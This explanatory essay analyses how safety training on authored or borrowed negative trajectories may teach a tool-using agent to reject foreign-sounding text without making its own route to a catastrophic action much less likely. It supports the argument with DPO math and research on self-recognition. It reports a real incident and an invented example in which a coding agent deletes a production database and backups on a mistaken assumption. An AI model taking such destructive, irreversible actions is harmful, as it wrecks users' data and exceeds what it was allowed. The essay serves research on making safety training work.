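# When safety training teaches a model to reject foreign-sounding text instead of the catastrophic action

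## What does it mean to learn the style of bad examples instead of avoiding the bad action?

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, which it uses by writing commands that software executes. To keep agents from doing damage, developers train them to be less likely to produce examples of damaging behaviour. Besides the harmful action, each example has a vocabulary, a layout and a tone, and training can make that style less probable while leaving the action about as probable as before. The risk is greatest for harms that an agent almost never commits by itself, because a person or another model has to write the examples, often in a style unlike the agent's own.

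Suppose a company gives a coding agent command-line access to a server. The disk is almost full, and an employee asks the agent to free as much space as possible. The largest directory on the disk holds the production database, the live copy on which all the company's orders and accounts depend, and the backups sit in a folder inside it. Deleting that directory would be a *catastrophic action*: a step with severe, irreversible harm. A safety engineer who wants to train the agent against it might write this example:

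> Disk full. Biggest dir = /srv/db. Deleting. `TOOL:shell CMD:"rm -rf /srv/db"` Done. Space freed.

In the very rare run where the agent did the same damage unaided, the text would look more like this:

> I'll first check what is using the space, so that we don't remove anything important. `{"name": "shell", "arguments": {"command": "du -sh /srv/*"}}` The directory `/srv/db` takes up 410 GB, and its top-level files haven't changed since March. That matches the migration described in the README, so this looks like the old copy that stayed behind. I'll remove it and then confirm that the disk has recovered. `{"name": "shell", "arguments": {"command": "rm -rf /srv/db"}}`

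Both texts are invented, and both end in the same catastrophic command. They differ in almost everything else, including length, punctuation, the format of the tool call, and the check beforehand. The second text also gives a reason, which is false because the migration never finished, but a reader would need to know the server to notice.

An incident similar to the second version happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. A coding agent, the programming tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the company's system. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at the hosting provider, Railway. The volume held the production database and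 its backups. When asked to explain, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its action, but a plausible, mistaken assumption would fit the circumstances. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported that Railway later restored the data, apparently in full. Developers do train against this kind of harm. The first model-specific safety measure in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card is titled "Avoid data-destructive actions".

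### The terms

The *policy* is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over what it writes or does next. A *tool call* is a stretch of the model's text, in a fixed format, that the surrounding software executes. The *trajectory* is the full record of one run: reasoning, messages, tool calls and tool results. If $x$ is the request with its context and $y$ is what the model writes, the policy gives $y$ the probability

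$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

a product with one factor for every token, that is, for every word or fragment of a word. (Tool results come from the environment; they enter the context, but the model doesn't write them.) The letter $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, which training changes.

Training raises the probability of a *positive* example and lowers the probability of a *negative* one. An example is *on-policy* if the model being trained produced it, and *off-policy* if it came from anywhere else, even a closely related model. The engineer's blunt deletion is an *authored negative*, a bad trajectory that someone wrote or edited to serve as a negative. A *borrowed negative* is a bad trajectory that a developer takes from another model or an incident log.

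The polite deletion shows the agent's *own route*, the steps the policy itself would take to reach the catastrophic action. It is written in the agent's *own voice*, with the phrasing, formatting and habits typical of its output. The engineer's version is in a *foreign style*. The odd `TOOL:` prefix is a *source cue*, a feature that reveals who produced the text but has no bearing on whether the action is dangerous.

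### Why the agent's own runs rarely supply the negative

One could let the agent work on disk-cleaning requests in a sandbox, wait until it deletes a database, and train on that run. The trouble is the number of runs. If the deletion occurs once in a million runs, then 100,000 runs yield an expected

$$100{,}000 \times 10^{-6} = 0.1$$

examples. The chance of seeing even one is about 9.5%. It would take some three million runs to have a 95% chance of a single example, and about a billion to collect a thousand. The same rate is still too high to ignore after release, since an agent that handles a million such requests a day would delete about one database a day.

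A developer can quickly collect on-policy negatives, which are bad examples the model generated itself, from an agent that often misbehaves. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, tested 19 open-weight models on ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks with simulated tools. All of them scored poorly on safety, and they typically acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, tested one small open model on 498 simulated office tasks before any further training. They counted 94 irreversible calls, such as deletions and sent emails, that it made without the user's confirmation. As an agent improves, the supply of such examples runs out, and the failures that remain are the rare catastrophic ones.

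So the negatives come from elsewhere. Kovalenko and Redchych write that developers of tool-using agents usually collect them from model failures or make them by altering good runs ad hoc. They made many of their own with rules, one of which replaces a correct run's request to confirm a deletion with the deletion itself. Plaut had 27 models each attempt all 144 tasks and used the resulting 3,888 trajectories as training material for four models. In *RePolicy* (2026), a model invents whole safe and unsafe trajectories, including the user's request, the tool calls and the tools' replies, but this data trains a separate safeguard model, not the agent.

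Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR-ToolKit*, describe one such production line in detail. They trained a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to write out a trace of safety checks before its answer. The "tools" in the trace are named reasoning steps, such as a risk scorer or an intent classifier, and they act on nothing outside the text. The good traces came from a pipeline running on Google's Gemini-3.0-Pro. To get bad ones, Xu and colleagues had Gemini damage good traces with one of five errors, picked at random:

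- leaving out an essential tool
- choosing an unsuitable tool
- filling a tool's entry with a different kind of analysis from the one its name promises
- making up content
- breaking the logic between one step and the next

This gave 3,000 damaged traces. The researchers then fine-tuned a second, small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on these traces and used it to write the rejected side of all 18,654 training pairs.

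Xu and colleagues call the rejected traces "on-distribution" for the model in training. This is partly true, because one of their two target models started from the same 3B weights as the model that wrote those traces. But that writer was still a separate model, tuned to make mistakes, and Gemini wrote the chosen traces. Anyone who could recognise the writer could therefore label every pair without looking for an error. Training on the pairs raised the share of answers with the top safety score, averaged over five benchmarks, from 65.9% to 70.8% for the smaller target model and from 73.2% to 77.0% for the larger. The scores don't show how much the models learned from the errors and how much from the difference between writers. The study also concerns reasoning traces in a question-answering model, so it documents how developers make rejected examples but doesn't test catastrophic tool calls.

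### How training uses the negatives

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains on pairs. For the same request $x$ it takes a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, and it raises the probability of the chosen one relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model, the reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

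The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training averages the loss over all pairs. The square bracket holds the margin, which is how much more strongly the policy now favours the chosen response than the reference did. $\beta$ controls how far the policy may move from the reference. At the start the two models are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. With the common setting $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 50 reduces the loss to 0.007, and the pair then has almost no effect on the weights. Because the margin is a difference, it can grow because the chosen response gains probability, the rejected one loses it, or both.

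Other losses need only the negative. Kovalenko and Redchych used two of them. *Unlikelihood training* penalises the model for each token of the negative to which it still gives a high probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}} = -\frac{1}{|S^-|}\sum_{t\in S^-}\log\bigl(1-\pi_\theta(y^-_t\mid x, y^-_{<t})\bigr)$$

Here $S^-$ is the stretch of the negative that training is meant to suppress, and $|S^-|$ is its length in tokens. *Negative preference optimization* (NPO) compares the whole stretch with the reference model, as DPO does, but without a chosen response:

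$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The loss pushes down a negative example's probability less strongly once that example has become much less probable than it was under the reference model, which limits the suppression. A loss that only lowers probabilities can ruin a model's ordinary output, so Kovalenko and Redchych added a term that raises the probability of the correct turn at every step.

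The choice of $S^-$ matters a good deal. In the final version of the experiments, $S^-$ begins at the first token where the bad turn differs from the good one and stops before any ending the two share. In an earlier round, it ran to the end of the turn and so included the closing tag that every tool call needs. That round also had two scaling mistakes, and after it the NPO and DPO models left between 29% and 68% of their tool-call blocks unclosed. The problem didn't show in the training curves. The loss on the negatives had gone to zero, partly because the models had become less likely to write the closing tag, which had nothing to do with the mistakes in the examples.

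### The four cells

Two properties of a trajectory are at issue, the voice it is in and whether its action is dangerous. They combine in four ways, here for the disk-cleaning request:

| | Safe action | Dangerous action |
|---|---|---|
| **Own voice** | The agent checks the directories, clears old caches and asks about the rest. Its ordinary runs supply plenty of these. | The agent checks, finds a plausible reason and deletes the database. Sampling almost never supplies one. |
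| **Foreign style** | A blunt, oddly formatted run that deletes only temporary files. Developers have little reason to collect these. | A blunt, oddly formatted run that deletes the database. These are the authored and borrowed negatives. |

If a developer takes positive examples from the agent's good runs and negative examples from an engineer or another model, every safe action is written in the agent's own voice and every dangerous one in a different voice. A model could fit these examples by learning to avoid database deletions or by learning to avoid blunt, oddly formatted text. The training loss can be low in either case.

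In Plaut's data, by contrast, the chosen and rejected trajectories came from the same pool of 27 models, so neither side had a style of its own. Some imbalance probably remained. Plaut added OpenAI models to the pool because the open-weight ones produced too few safe runs, and the GPT-5 models then scored well above the rest on safety, so they would have supplied more than their share of the chosen trajectories.

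The failure itself is a matter of which probabilities move. After training, the foreign-style dangerous text has become very improbable, while the own-voice dangerous text keeps nearly its old probability. Take the one-in-a-million agent again and suppose, generously, that one in a thousand of its rare deletions would come out in something like the engineer's style. Its total risk is then

$$\underbrace{0.999\times10^{-6}}_{\text{own voice}} + \underbrace{0.001\times10^{-6}}_{\text{foreign style}} = 10^{-6}.$$

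If training removes the second term completely and leaves the first alone, the risk falls by only a tenth of one percent. The loss is still low, and new negatives by the same engineer look as well suppressed as those in the training set. *Safe* text in the foreign style has probably become less likely too, so comparing all four cells can expose the problem. A model can also learn partly to avoid the style and partly to avoid the action. Its own route to the catastrophic action then becomes less probable, but by much less than the authored negatives suggest.

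A model that learned nothing is a different case, and easier to detect. The learning rate may have been too low or the run too short. The authored negative is about as probable after training as before, and the loss has hardly moved, so an engineer can see from the training curve that something went wrong.

Later unlearning is a different failure, in which the agent learns to avoid the action but further training undoes this. Plaut cites several studies in which a small number of adversarial examples undid the safety training of chat models. In Plaut's own experiments, four agent models went through DPO for safety and then DPO for helpfulness, and on average they kept 84% of the safety gain, measured against models trained for helpfulness alone. Plaut has not ruled out that the helpfulness training was weak. To tell unlearning from the style failure, a developer has to measure the probability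 of the agent's own route to the action after safety training and before any further training. With unlearning, the route is improbable at that point and becomes more probable later, whereas with the style failure, safety training never made it much less probable.

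## Why can the training loss be satisfied by style alone?

A policy can reach a low DPO loss by learning any difference that reliably distinguishes the chosen texts from the rejected ones, even one that has nothing to do with danger. The evidence for this is partly mathematical and partly from classifiers and chat models. None of it comes from agents taking catastrophic actions.

### The score that minimises the loss

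DPO in effect gives each response a score, which is $\beta$ times the change in its log-probability since training began:

$$s(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The loss on a pair is $-\log\sigma\bigl(s(y^+)-s(y^-)\bigr)$, so only the difference between the two scores matters. Suppose that, for some request, the chosen responses come from a distribution $p^+$ and the rejected ones, independently, from $p^-$. Take any two texts $a$ and $b$. The pair with $a$ as the chosen response and $b$ as the rejected one turns up with probability $p^+(a)\,p^-(b)$, and the reverse pair with probability $p^+(b)\,p^-(a)$. Writing $d$ for $s(a)-s(b)$, the two kinds of pair together add

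$$-\,p^+(a)\,p^-(b)\log\sigma(d)\;-\;p^+(b)\,p^-(a)\log\sigma(-d)$$

to the average loss. The derivative with respect to $d$ is zero when

$$e^{d}=\frac{p^+(a)\,p^-(b)}{p^+(b)\,p^-(a)},\qquad\text{or}\qquad d=\log\frac{p^+(a)}{p^-(a)}-\log\frac{p^+(b)}{p^-(b)}.$$

One score meets this condition for every choice of $a$ and $b$ at once:

$$s^*(y)=\log\frac{p^+(y)}{p^-(y)}+C,$$

where $C$ is the same for all responses to the request. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, express the same result as a policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,(p^+/p^-)^{1/\beta}$ up to a constant. They don't need the usual assumption that the labels follow a particular statistical model of human preference. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) likewise treats DPO as a way of estimating a likelihood ratio.

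The ratio contains no term for danger. Suppose a deletion command occurs in 90% of the negatives and 1% of the positives, and the odd `TOOL:` prefix occurs at the same rates. If the two are independent within each source, each adds $\log(0.01/0.9)\approx-4.5$ to the score of a text that contains it. A harmless clean-up with the prefix is then penalized as much as a deletion without it.

For a rare catastrophic action, style and danger always occur together in the data, so the positives and negatives are completely separated. The ratio is infinite for the positives and zero for the negatives, so no finite score minimises the loss, which only approaches zero as the gap between their scores widens. The ratio is $0/0$ for the agent's own route to the deletion and for safe text in the foreign style, because neither source contains such texts, so the data don't determine the score of either.

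In a related result, Pan and colleagues prove that a DPO gradient step leaves the probability of a response unchanged if the response lies outside the distribution that supplied the pairs. They have good responses in mind, but the result applies equally to bad ones. However, it can hold only for a model that adjusts each response separately. In a real network, all responses share the same weights, so a step on one text also changes the probabilities of others, and the question is which ones and by how much.

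*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) solves the equation in the other direction, for the case where the chosen responses are the reference model's own. To arrive at a target policy $\pi^*$, the rejected responses have to come from a distribution proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi^*(y)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

Suppose the target policy writes dangerous text a thousand times less often than the model but is otherwise the same. With $\beta=1$, the right negatives are the model's own outputs, including safe ones, with the dangerous ones over-represented by a factor of a thousand. An engineer's blunt deletions would almost never appear in that mixture.

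Pan and colleagues also found that, with the chosen responses fixed, the quality of the rejected responses made little difference to the trained models' average performance on ordinary tasks. An action that occurs once in a million runs has no visible effect on such an average, so the finding doesn't show that the source of the rejected responses is unimportant for preventing that action.

### A constructed example with two features

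Let $\beta=1$, and let the score depend on just two features, each with a weight that training can change:

$$s = w_{\text{act}}\,A + w_{\text{sty}}\,S$$

$A$ is 1 for a safe action and 0 for a dangerous one. $S$ is 3 for the agent's own voice and 0 for the foreign style, so the gap in $S$ is three times the gap in $A$. Both weights start at zero.

Every training pair sets a safe own-voice text against a dangerous foreign one, so the margin is $m=w_{\text{act}}+3w_{\text{sty}}$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the weights by

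$$\Delta(w_{\text{act}},\,w_{\text{sty}})=\eta\,\sigma(-m)\cdot(1,\,3).$$

The weights therefore grow in the ratio 1:3 from beginning to end. When the margin reaches 5 they are 0.5 and 1.5, and the loss is close to zero. Compared with safe own-voice text, the other texts have lost probability by these factors:

| | Safe action | Dangerous action |
|---|---|---|
| **Own voice** | 1 (the baseline) | 1.65 |
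| **Foreign style** | 90 | 148 |

An engineer who checks the training examples sees that the bad text has become 148 times less likely. But the agent's own deletion has become only 1.65 times less likely, while a harmless clean-up in the engineer's style has become 90 times less likely.

Other weights would give the same loss on these pairs. With 5 and 0, the model would have learned the intended lesson in full. With −1 and 2, the margin is also 5, but the agent's own deletion would have become 2.7 times *more* likely. Gradient descent reaches 0.5 and 1.5 only because, starting from zero weights, the loss falls fastest in that direction.

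If the engineer also writes the positives in the same blunt style, the pairs differ by 1 on action and 0 on style, so training puts all the weight on the action. At a margin of 5, dangerous text is 148 times less likely in either style. Reaching that margin takes ten times as many steps as before, because each step widens it by a tenth as much. But even if training stops after the original number of steps, the action weight is about 2.6, and the agent's own deletion is about 14 times less likely instead of 1.65 times.

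### Why learning stops early

The factor $\sigma(-m)$ in the step is 0.5 at the start and 0.0067 at a margin of 5, about 75 times smaller. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) derives the same shrinking factor for DPO on real language models. The factor depends only on the margin $m$, so it shrinks by the same amount however the policy separates the pairs.

In the example, making the agent's own deletion 148 times less likely would require an action weight of 5. Because the style weight grows alongside the action weight, the margin would have to reach 50 by then, where the factor is about $2\times10^{-22}$. With small steps of a fixed size, this would take more than $10^{19}$ times as long as reaching a margin of 5 did, so more training on the same pairs would not solve the problem.

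*Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes this as a general tendency of neural networks trained with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. (DPO's loss is also a cross-entropy, for the task of telling which response in a pair is the chosen one.) In the paper's simplest demonstration, a network with 500 hidden units learns to sort points in a plane into two classes. When no straight line divides the classes, the network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. When the points are shifted slightly so that a straight line can just divide them, the network uses the horizontal coordinate and ignores the vertical one. Longer training, the usual forms of regularisation, a different optimiser and a different architecture all fail to restore the curved boundary.

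The paper also proves a version of the effect for two features of unequal strength, under simplifying assumptions that make the network behave linearly. If the examples couple the two features, strengthening the stronger one reduces the network's final response to the weaker. So a more conspicuous foreign style can leave the model less sensitive to the action than a subtler style would. The paper notes that ignoring the other features can prevent overfitting if the dominant feature still goes with the label when the model is in use. That condition fails when an agent reaches a catastrophe by its own route, because the foreign style is absent.

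This behaviour is called shortcut learning, which means relying on a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the designer intended. It is well known in reward models, which score a chat model's answers during training. *DynaCF* (2026) lists length, formatting, confidence markers and template-like expressions among the features that such models have come to reward, and *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) cites work in which they favoured longer answers that were no more helpful. In those cases the shortcut competes with an intended signal that varies from pair to pair. With authored negatives, the shortcut can agree with the intended signal on every pair, so no training example penalises it.

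### Why style is usually the larger difference

A text's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. Style affects nearly all of them, whereas the catastrophic part of a deletion may be the few tokens that name the directory. With $\beta=0.1$, a scaled margin of 5 requires a change of 50 in the log-probabilities. If a rejected trajectory has 300 tokens, making each about 15% less likely is enough. If only five tokens' probabilities changed, each token would have to become 22,000 times less likely.

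Training may also put less pressure on each fatal token. *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives how strongly the probability of a selected option responds to a change in its logit, the raw number from which the model computes that probability. The response is $1-p$, where $p$ is the option's probability. In the engineer's example from the disk-cleaning task, the agent would hardly ever write the abrupt opening, so $1-p$ is close to 1 there. Before the command, the text has already named `/srv/db` and announced the deletion. If the agent therefore gives the directory name in the command a probability of 99%, the response at that token is 0.01.

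Repetition also favours style. One engineer's habits recur in every negative example, so their effects on the weights add up. The dangerous steps vary between examples, such as deleting a volume, overwriting a backup or revoking a key, and their effects add up only to the extent that the model represents these steps as similar.

That last condition is also the best reason for optimism. The 3 and the 1 in the example stand for differences inside the model, which needn't match what a human reader notices. A capable model may already represent irreversible harm strongly before safety training starts. If the difference in action were 3 and the difference in style 1, the same training to a margin of 5 would make the agent's own deletion 90 times less likely. Both outcomes are mathematically possible, and experiments are needed to find out which one occurs.

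### How well a single habit predicts the label

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for how much one stylistic feature reveals when all the chosen responses come from one model and all the rejected ones from another. Let $p_c$ be the share of chosen responses that have the feature and $p_r$ the share of rejected ones. A classifier that looks only at this feature, and guesses when both responses have it or both lack it, picks out the chosen response with accuracy

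$$\text{Acc}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|.$$

If a one-word sentence such as "Deleting." appears in 5% of the positives and 95% of the negatives, then only the negative has it in $0.95\times0.95=90.25\%$ of pairs, and the classifier gets these right. In another 9.5% of pairs, both texts have it or neither does, and guessing is right half the time, which brings the total accuracy to 95%. Curci and colleagues assume that the two responses are independent, but the result doesn't require this. The accuracy is one half plus half the difference between the two frequencies, so the formula also holds for negatives that a developer makes by editing good runs.

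Weak cues are enough if there are many of them. A feature that appears in 40% of one set of responses and 60% of the other identifies the chosen response with only 60% accuracy. Fifty such features, if independent, would together identify it in about 98% of pairs.

Collecting more pairs from the same two sources doesn't help, since the gap between $p_c$ and $p_r$ is a property of the sources. A million pairs give the same 95% as a thousand, only estimated more exactly. Style can also identify the chosen response when the overall gap is zero. Suppose the negatives use headings more often than the positives in database tasks (90% against 10%) and less often in email tasks (10% against 90%). Headings are then equally common in the positives and negatives overall, but within each kind of task they identify the chosen response with 90% accuracy, and the model can easily tell the tasks apart. Curci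 and colleagues prove this version of the formula too.

A mixed pool of writers can help because the gap then changes sign from pair to pair. If one writer uses the telltale sentence 95% of the time and another 5%, and each is equally likely to supply the rejected response, the gap is $+0.9$ in half the pairs and $-0.9$ in the other half. The average gap is then zero, and the feature's accuracy is 50%. Curci and colleagues generalize this in their second proposition, which replaces the fixed gap with its average over the pool. That average is zero if the labeler considers only the qualities that matter and the stylistic feature is unrelated to those qualities across the pool. Their experiments on chat models broadly agree with this.

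The second of those conditions often fails. For instance, stronger models may write longer answers, in which case length still predicts the label no matter how many models contribute. This kind of problem is hard to avoid when catastrophic actions are rare, because the agent itself can supply safe runs to the pool but almost no dangerous ones. If the agent writes half the positives and none of the negatives, its style alone is enough to identify the chosen response with 75% accuracy, even when the other writers are perfectly balanced.

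### Losses without positives

It might seem that the trouble comes from the contrast with the positives, and that a loss that only pushes negatives down would avoid it. Let $y^-$ be a foreign negative and $y^{\text{own}}$ the agent's own route to the same harm. A step of size $\eta$ against the negative changes the weights by $-\eta\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)$, where $\nabla$ denotes the gradient with respect to the weights. To first order, the effect on the own route is

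$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y^{\text{own}}\mid x)\approx-\eta\,\bigl\langle\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^{\text{own}}\mid x),\;\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\bigr\rangle.$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is large when the two gradients point the same way. If it is greater than zero, the own route becomes less likely along with the negative. If it is zero, the own route's likelihood doesn't change, and if it is less than zero, the own route becomes more likely.

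In the two-feature example, the negative has a danger of 1 and a foreignness of 3, while the model's own route has a danger of 1 and a foreignness of 0. The negative's inner product with itself is $1+9=10$, and its inner product with the model's own route is 1. So when the negative's log-probability has fallen by 5, the own route's has fallen by 0.5, as with DPO.

The losses of this kind differ in when they stop and where they press:

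- Plain gradient ascent simply lowers the negative's log-probability at full strength. Huo and colleagues prove that repeated steps of this sort on the same example don't weaken as the example becomes less likely. The extra pressure still acts through the same inner product, so it does little for an own route that shares little with the negative.
- NPO eases off as the negative falls. With $\beta=0.1$, its force has dropped to about 1% of the original once the negative's log-probability is down by 50, whatever has happened to the own route.
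- Unlikelihood training has its strongest effect in a different place. For a token with probability $p$, the pressure on the logit works out at $p$ instead of $1-p$. It therefore falls mainly on tokens that the model already expects in that context, which in the engineer's example include the directory name and exclude the odd opening. This is an advantage on paper, although the model still learns it in a foreign context.

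### When the lesson carries over

For the last layer of the network, one can write the inner product out. Let $h$ be the hidden state, the vector in which the model sums up the context so far, and let $v$ be the token that follows. With $e_v$ for the vector that has a 1 at token $v$ and zeros elsewhere, and $\pi$ for the vector of all token probabilities, a token in the negative and a token in the own route (marked with a prime) contribute

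$$\langle h,h'\rangle\cdot\langle e_v-\pi,\;e_{v'}-\pi'\rangle.$$

The product is large and positive if the model represents the two contexts similarly and the two texts continue with the same token. Transfer should therefore be good when the model's internal state just before the fatal command is nearly the same in both voices, the command is the same, and the loss acts mainly on that command. Safe text in the model's own voice must also not share these features, or training will suppress it too.

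Experiments on unlearning, in which developers try to make a model forget facts, show that the choice of tokens can matter a lot. In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) trained models to forget facts about 200 well-known people, then tested the same facts in different formats. Gradient ascent on plain text reduced the probability of the right answer by 49% in fill-in-the-blank questions, but by only 20% in multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a letter that training had never suppressed. NPO showed a similar drop. Training the model to refuse questions transferred even less well to other formats, with a reduction of 58% for direct questions, 34% for fill-in-the-blank and 5% for multiple choice. These experiments tested facts in a chat model, not actions by an agent, but training against `rm -rf /srv/db` may similarly do little about a call to a hosting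 provider's API that deletes the same data, as in the PocketOS incident.

Ren and Sutherland measured transfer between texts more directly, on small chat models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. During DPO, they tracked the probability of rewordings that were not in the training data. The rejected response lost probability faster than ChatGPT's rewordings of it, so part of the effect was specific to the exact wording. But those rewordings also lost probability faster than rewordings of the chosen response. ChatGPT wrote both sets of rewordings, so its style can't explain the difference, and something else about the rejected response must have carried over.

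But when Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned a model on one type of text and measured the effect on others, all the texts by ChatGPT influenced each other strongly, however much they differed in meaning. They suggest that a model's favourite phrases work as a kind of fingerprint. In the formula, a shared author can make the inner product large even without shared content. Their fine-tuning raised the probability of the training texts, but lowering it involves the same inner product with the opposite sign.

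Ren and Sutherland also describe a side effect they call squeezing. When training pushes down an option that was already unlikely, nearly all other options lose probability too, and the most likely one gains. In one of their DPO runs, the log-probability of the text made up of the model's top choices rose from −113 to −63. Foreign negatives are almost by definition unlikely texts, but the agent's own route consists largely of its top choices. Once the agent has wrongly concluded that a directory is an old copy, deleting it may well be the most likely next step. Squeezing could then make the catastrophic action more probable, though Ren and Sutherland didn't test a case like this.

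The chosen and rejected responses can also be too similar. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) shows that when their hidden states are very similar, DPO can lower the probability of both, and the lost probability may go to a worse response. In one experiment, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests reduced its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the most similar pairs from the data prevented this. A negative example that closely resembles the agent's own good runs therefore needs to differ clearly from them at the decisive step.

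All these accounts look at single steps or short stretches of training. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, followed the negatives' contribution over whole runs. They took the fully trained model's answers to new prompts and used the gradient inner product at earlier checkpoints to see whether the negative half of the loss was moving the model towards those answers or away from them. For DPO, they trained two small chat models on one set of prompts. On new prompts of the same kind, most of the movement towards the final answers came from the positives, and the negatives had no clear effect. On prompts from a different data set, the negatives first moved the model away from its final answers and only later towards them. Leaving out the negatives in that early phase still made the final model worse.

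So negatives can shape behaviour outside the training distribution. But the unfamiliar prompts in this study were ordinary requests for help, and the trained model readily gives the answers involved, whereas an agent almost never writes its own route to a catastrophe. The negatives would also begin to shape behaviour elsewhere only in the later phase of the run, and the pairs have little effect left by then if a foreign style has already made the margins large early on.

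## Can language models tell their own text from text written by others?

Language models represent a good deal of information about who wrote a text, but they often answer incorrectly when asked whether they wrote it themselves. The information matters more for safety training than the answers do, because to learn to avoid a foreign style, a model only needs to represent some difference between the two sources, whether or not it connects that difference with itself. Nearly all the evidence concerns chat models, though one study also covers transcripts of agents.

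### A direction tied to authorship

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, tested a small chat model on short summaries and continuations from four data sets. When the model saw two texts and had to pick its own, it did well, even against other AI models. Much of this success came from length, because its own texts were usually longer. After the researchers cut all texts to the same length, the model could still tell its own text from human text but could hardly tell it from other chat models' text. When it judged one text at a time, its accuracy against human text ranged from 52% to 66%. The base model, which had no chat training, stayed at chance.

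Text length is a confound in studies of self-knowledge, but in training a model can use it to tell the negative examples from the agent's own runs if the negative examples are consistently shorter.

To find out how the model decides whether it wrote a text, Ackerman and Panickssery took 290 pairs of texts, one by the model and one by a human, that it had judged correctly. They recorded the model's activations, the internal numbers that each layer passes on, and calculated the average difference between the two kinds of text. They then removed the parts of this difference that only reflected answer words such as "A", "yes" or "me". The result was a direction in the space of activations.

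Adding a multiple of this direction in the middle layers made the model identify every text as its own, and subtracting it made the model identify none. Removing the direction reduced the share of texts the model identified as its own from about 50% to under 30%, so the unmodified model relies on it. When the researchers added the direction only to the activations of the text being judged, and not to those of the answer, the model's answers still changed. This suggests that the direction affects how the model reads a text as well as which answer it picks.

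The direction tracks more than authorship. The texts that activated it most were cheerful and conversational, and those at the other end were unpleasant or technically complex. "Foreign" and "undesirable" may therefore overlap inside a chat model before any safety training on negatives begins. The base model's activations along the direction also differed between its own texts and human ones, but this difference didn't affect its answers about authorship.

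### Stronger signals in later work

Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, found a much clearer signal by examining the models' activations instead of their answers. They had four small models summarise 8,192 news articles in a sentence or two, then trained a linear classifier on the activations to tell these summaries from human ones. The classifier's AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen model summary above a randomly chosen human one, was at least 99.8% for every model, compared with 50% by chance.

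Perplexity, which is low when a model gives a text high probability, separated the summaries nearly as well as the classifier, with an AUROC of 97% or more. Without the prompt, perplexity did no better than chance, while the classifier still reached 98.6% or more. In DPO the prompt always precedes the response, so low probability is available as a strong cue. However, Ardoin and colleagues compared each model only with humans, so their classifier may have detected machine-written text in general rather than the model's own.

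In *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026), five chat models answered the same 20 questions, and each then read all the answers. Each model's entropy, or uncertainty about the next token, was lowest when it read its own answers. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. In OLMo-3, a 32-billion-parameter model whose developers published checkpoints from each stage of training, the effect first appeared after supervised fine-tuning, but only in the assistant's turn. DPO extended it to text in other positions. A large agent model has normally been through such stages before anyone trains it on catastrophic negatives, so it probably already has this sensitivity.

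G. and Lindsey traced part of the effect to an internal representation of surprise, or how improbable the latest token was under the model's prediction. When they raised this signal in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the model's next-token predictions became less certain.

Text can seem foreign to a model even if the same weights produced it. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write one-sentence summaries under different system prompts and then asked the ordinary assistant whether it had written them. The average probability of a "me" answer was 85–88% for its normal summaries and 89% for those written as a librarian, but only 5% for those written as a pirate. Predictability doesn't fully explain these results, since the model also denied writing famous passages that it could predict very easily. Negative examples that a developer gets by telling the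 agent to play a reckless character could seem foreign in the same way.

### Why the answers are unreliable

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked models directly in *Know Thyself?* and reached a nearly opposite conclusion. Ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, had to say which of the ten had written a text. They were right 10% to 11% of the time, and random guessing would give 10%. With 500-word texts, 97.7% of their guesses named a model from the GPT or Claude families, which had written 40% of the texts. When asked the simpler question of whether they had written a text themselves, most models did worse than if they had always said no.

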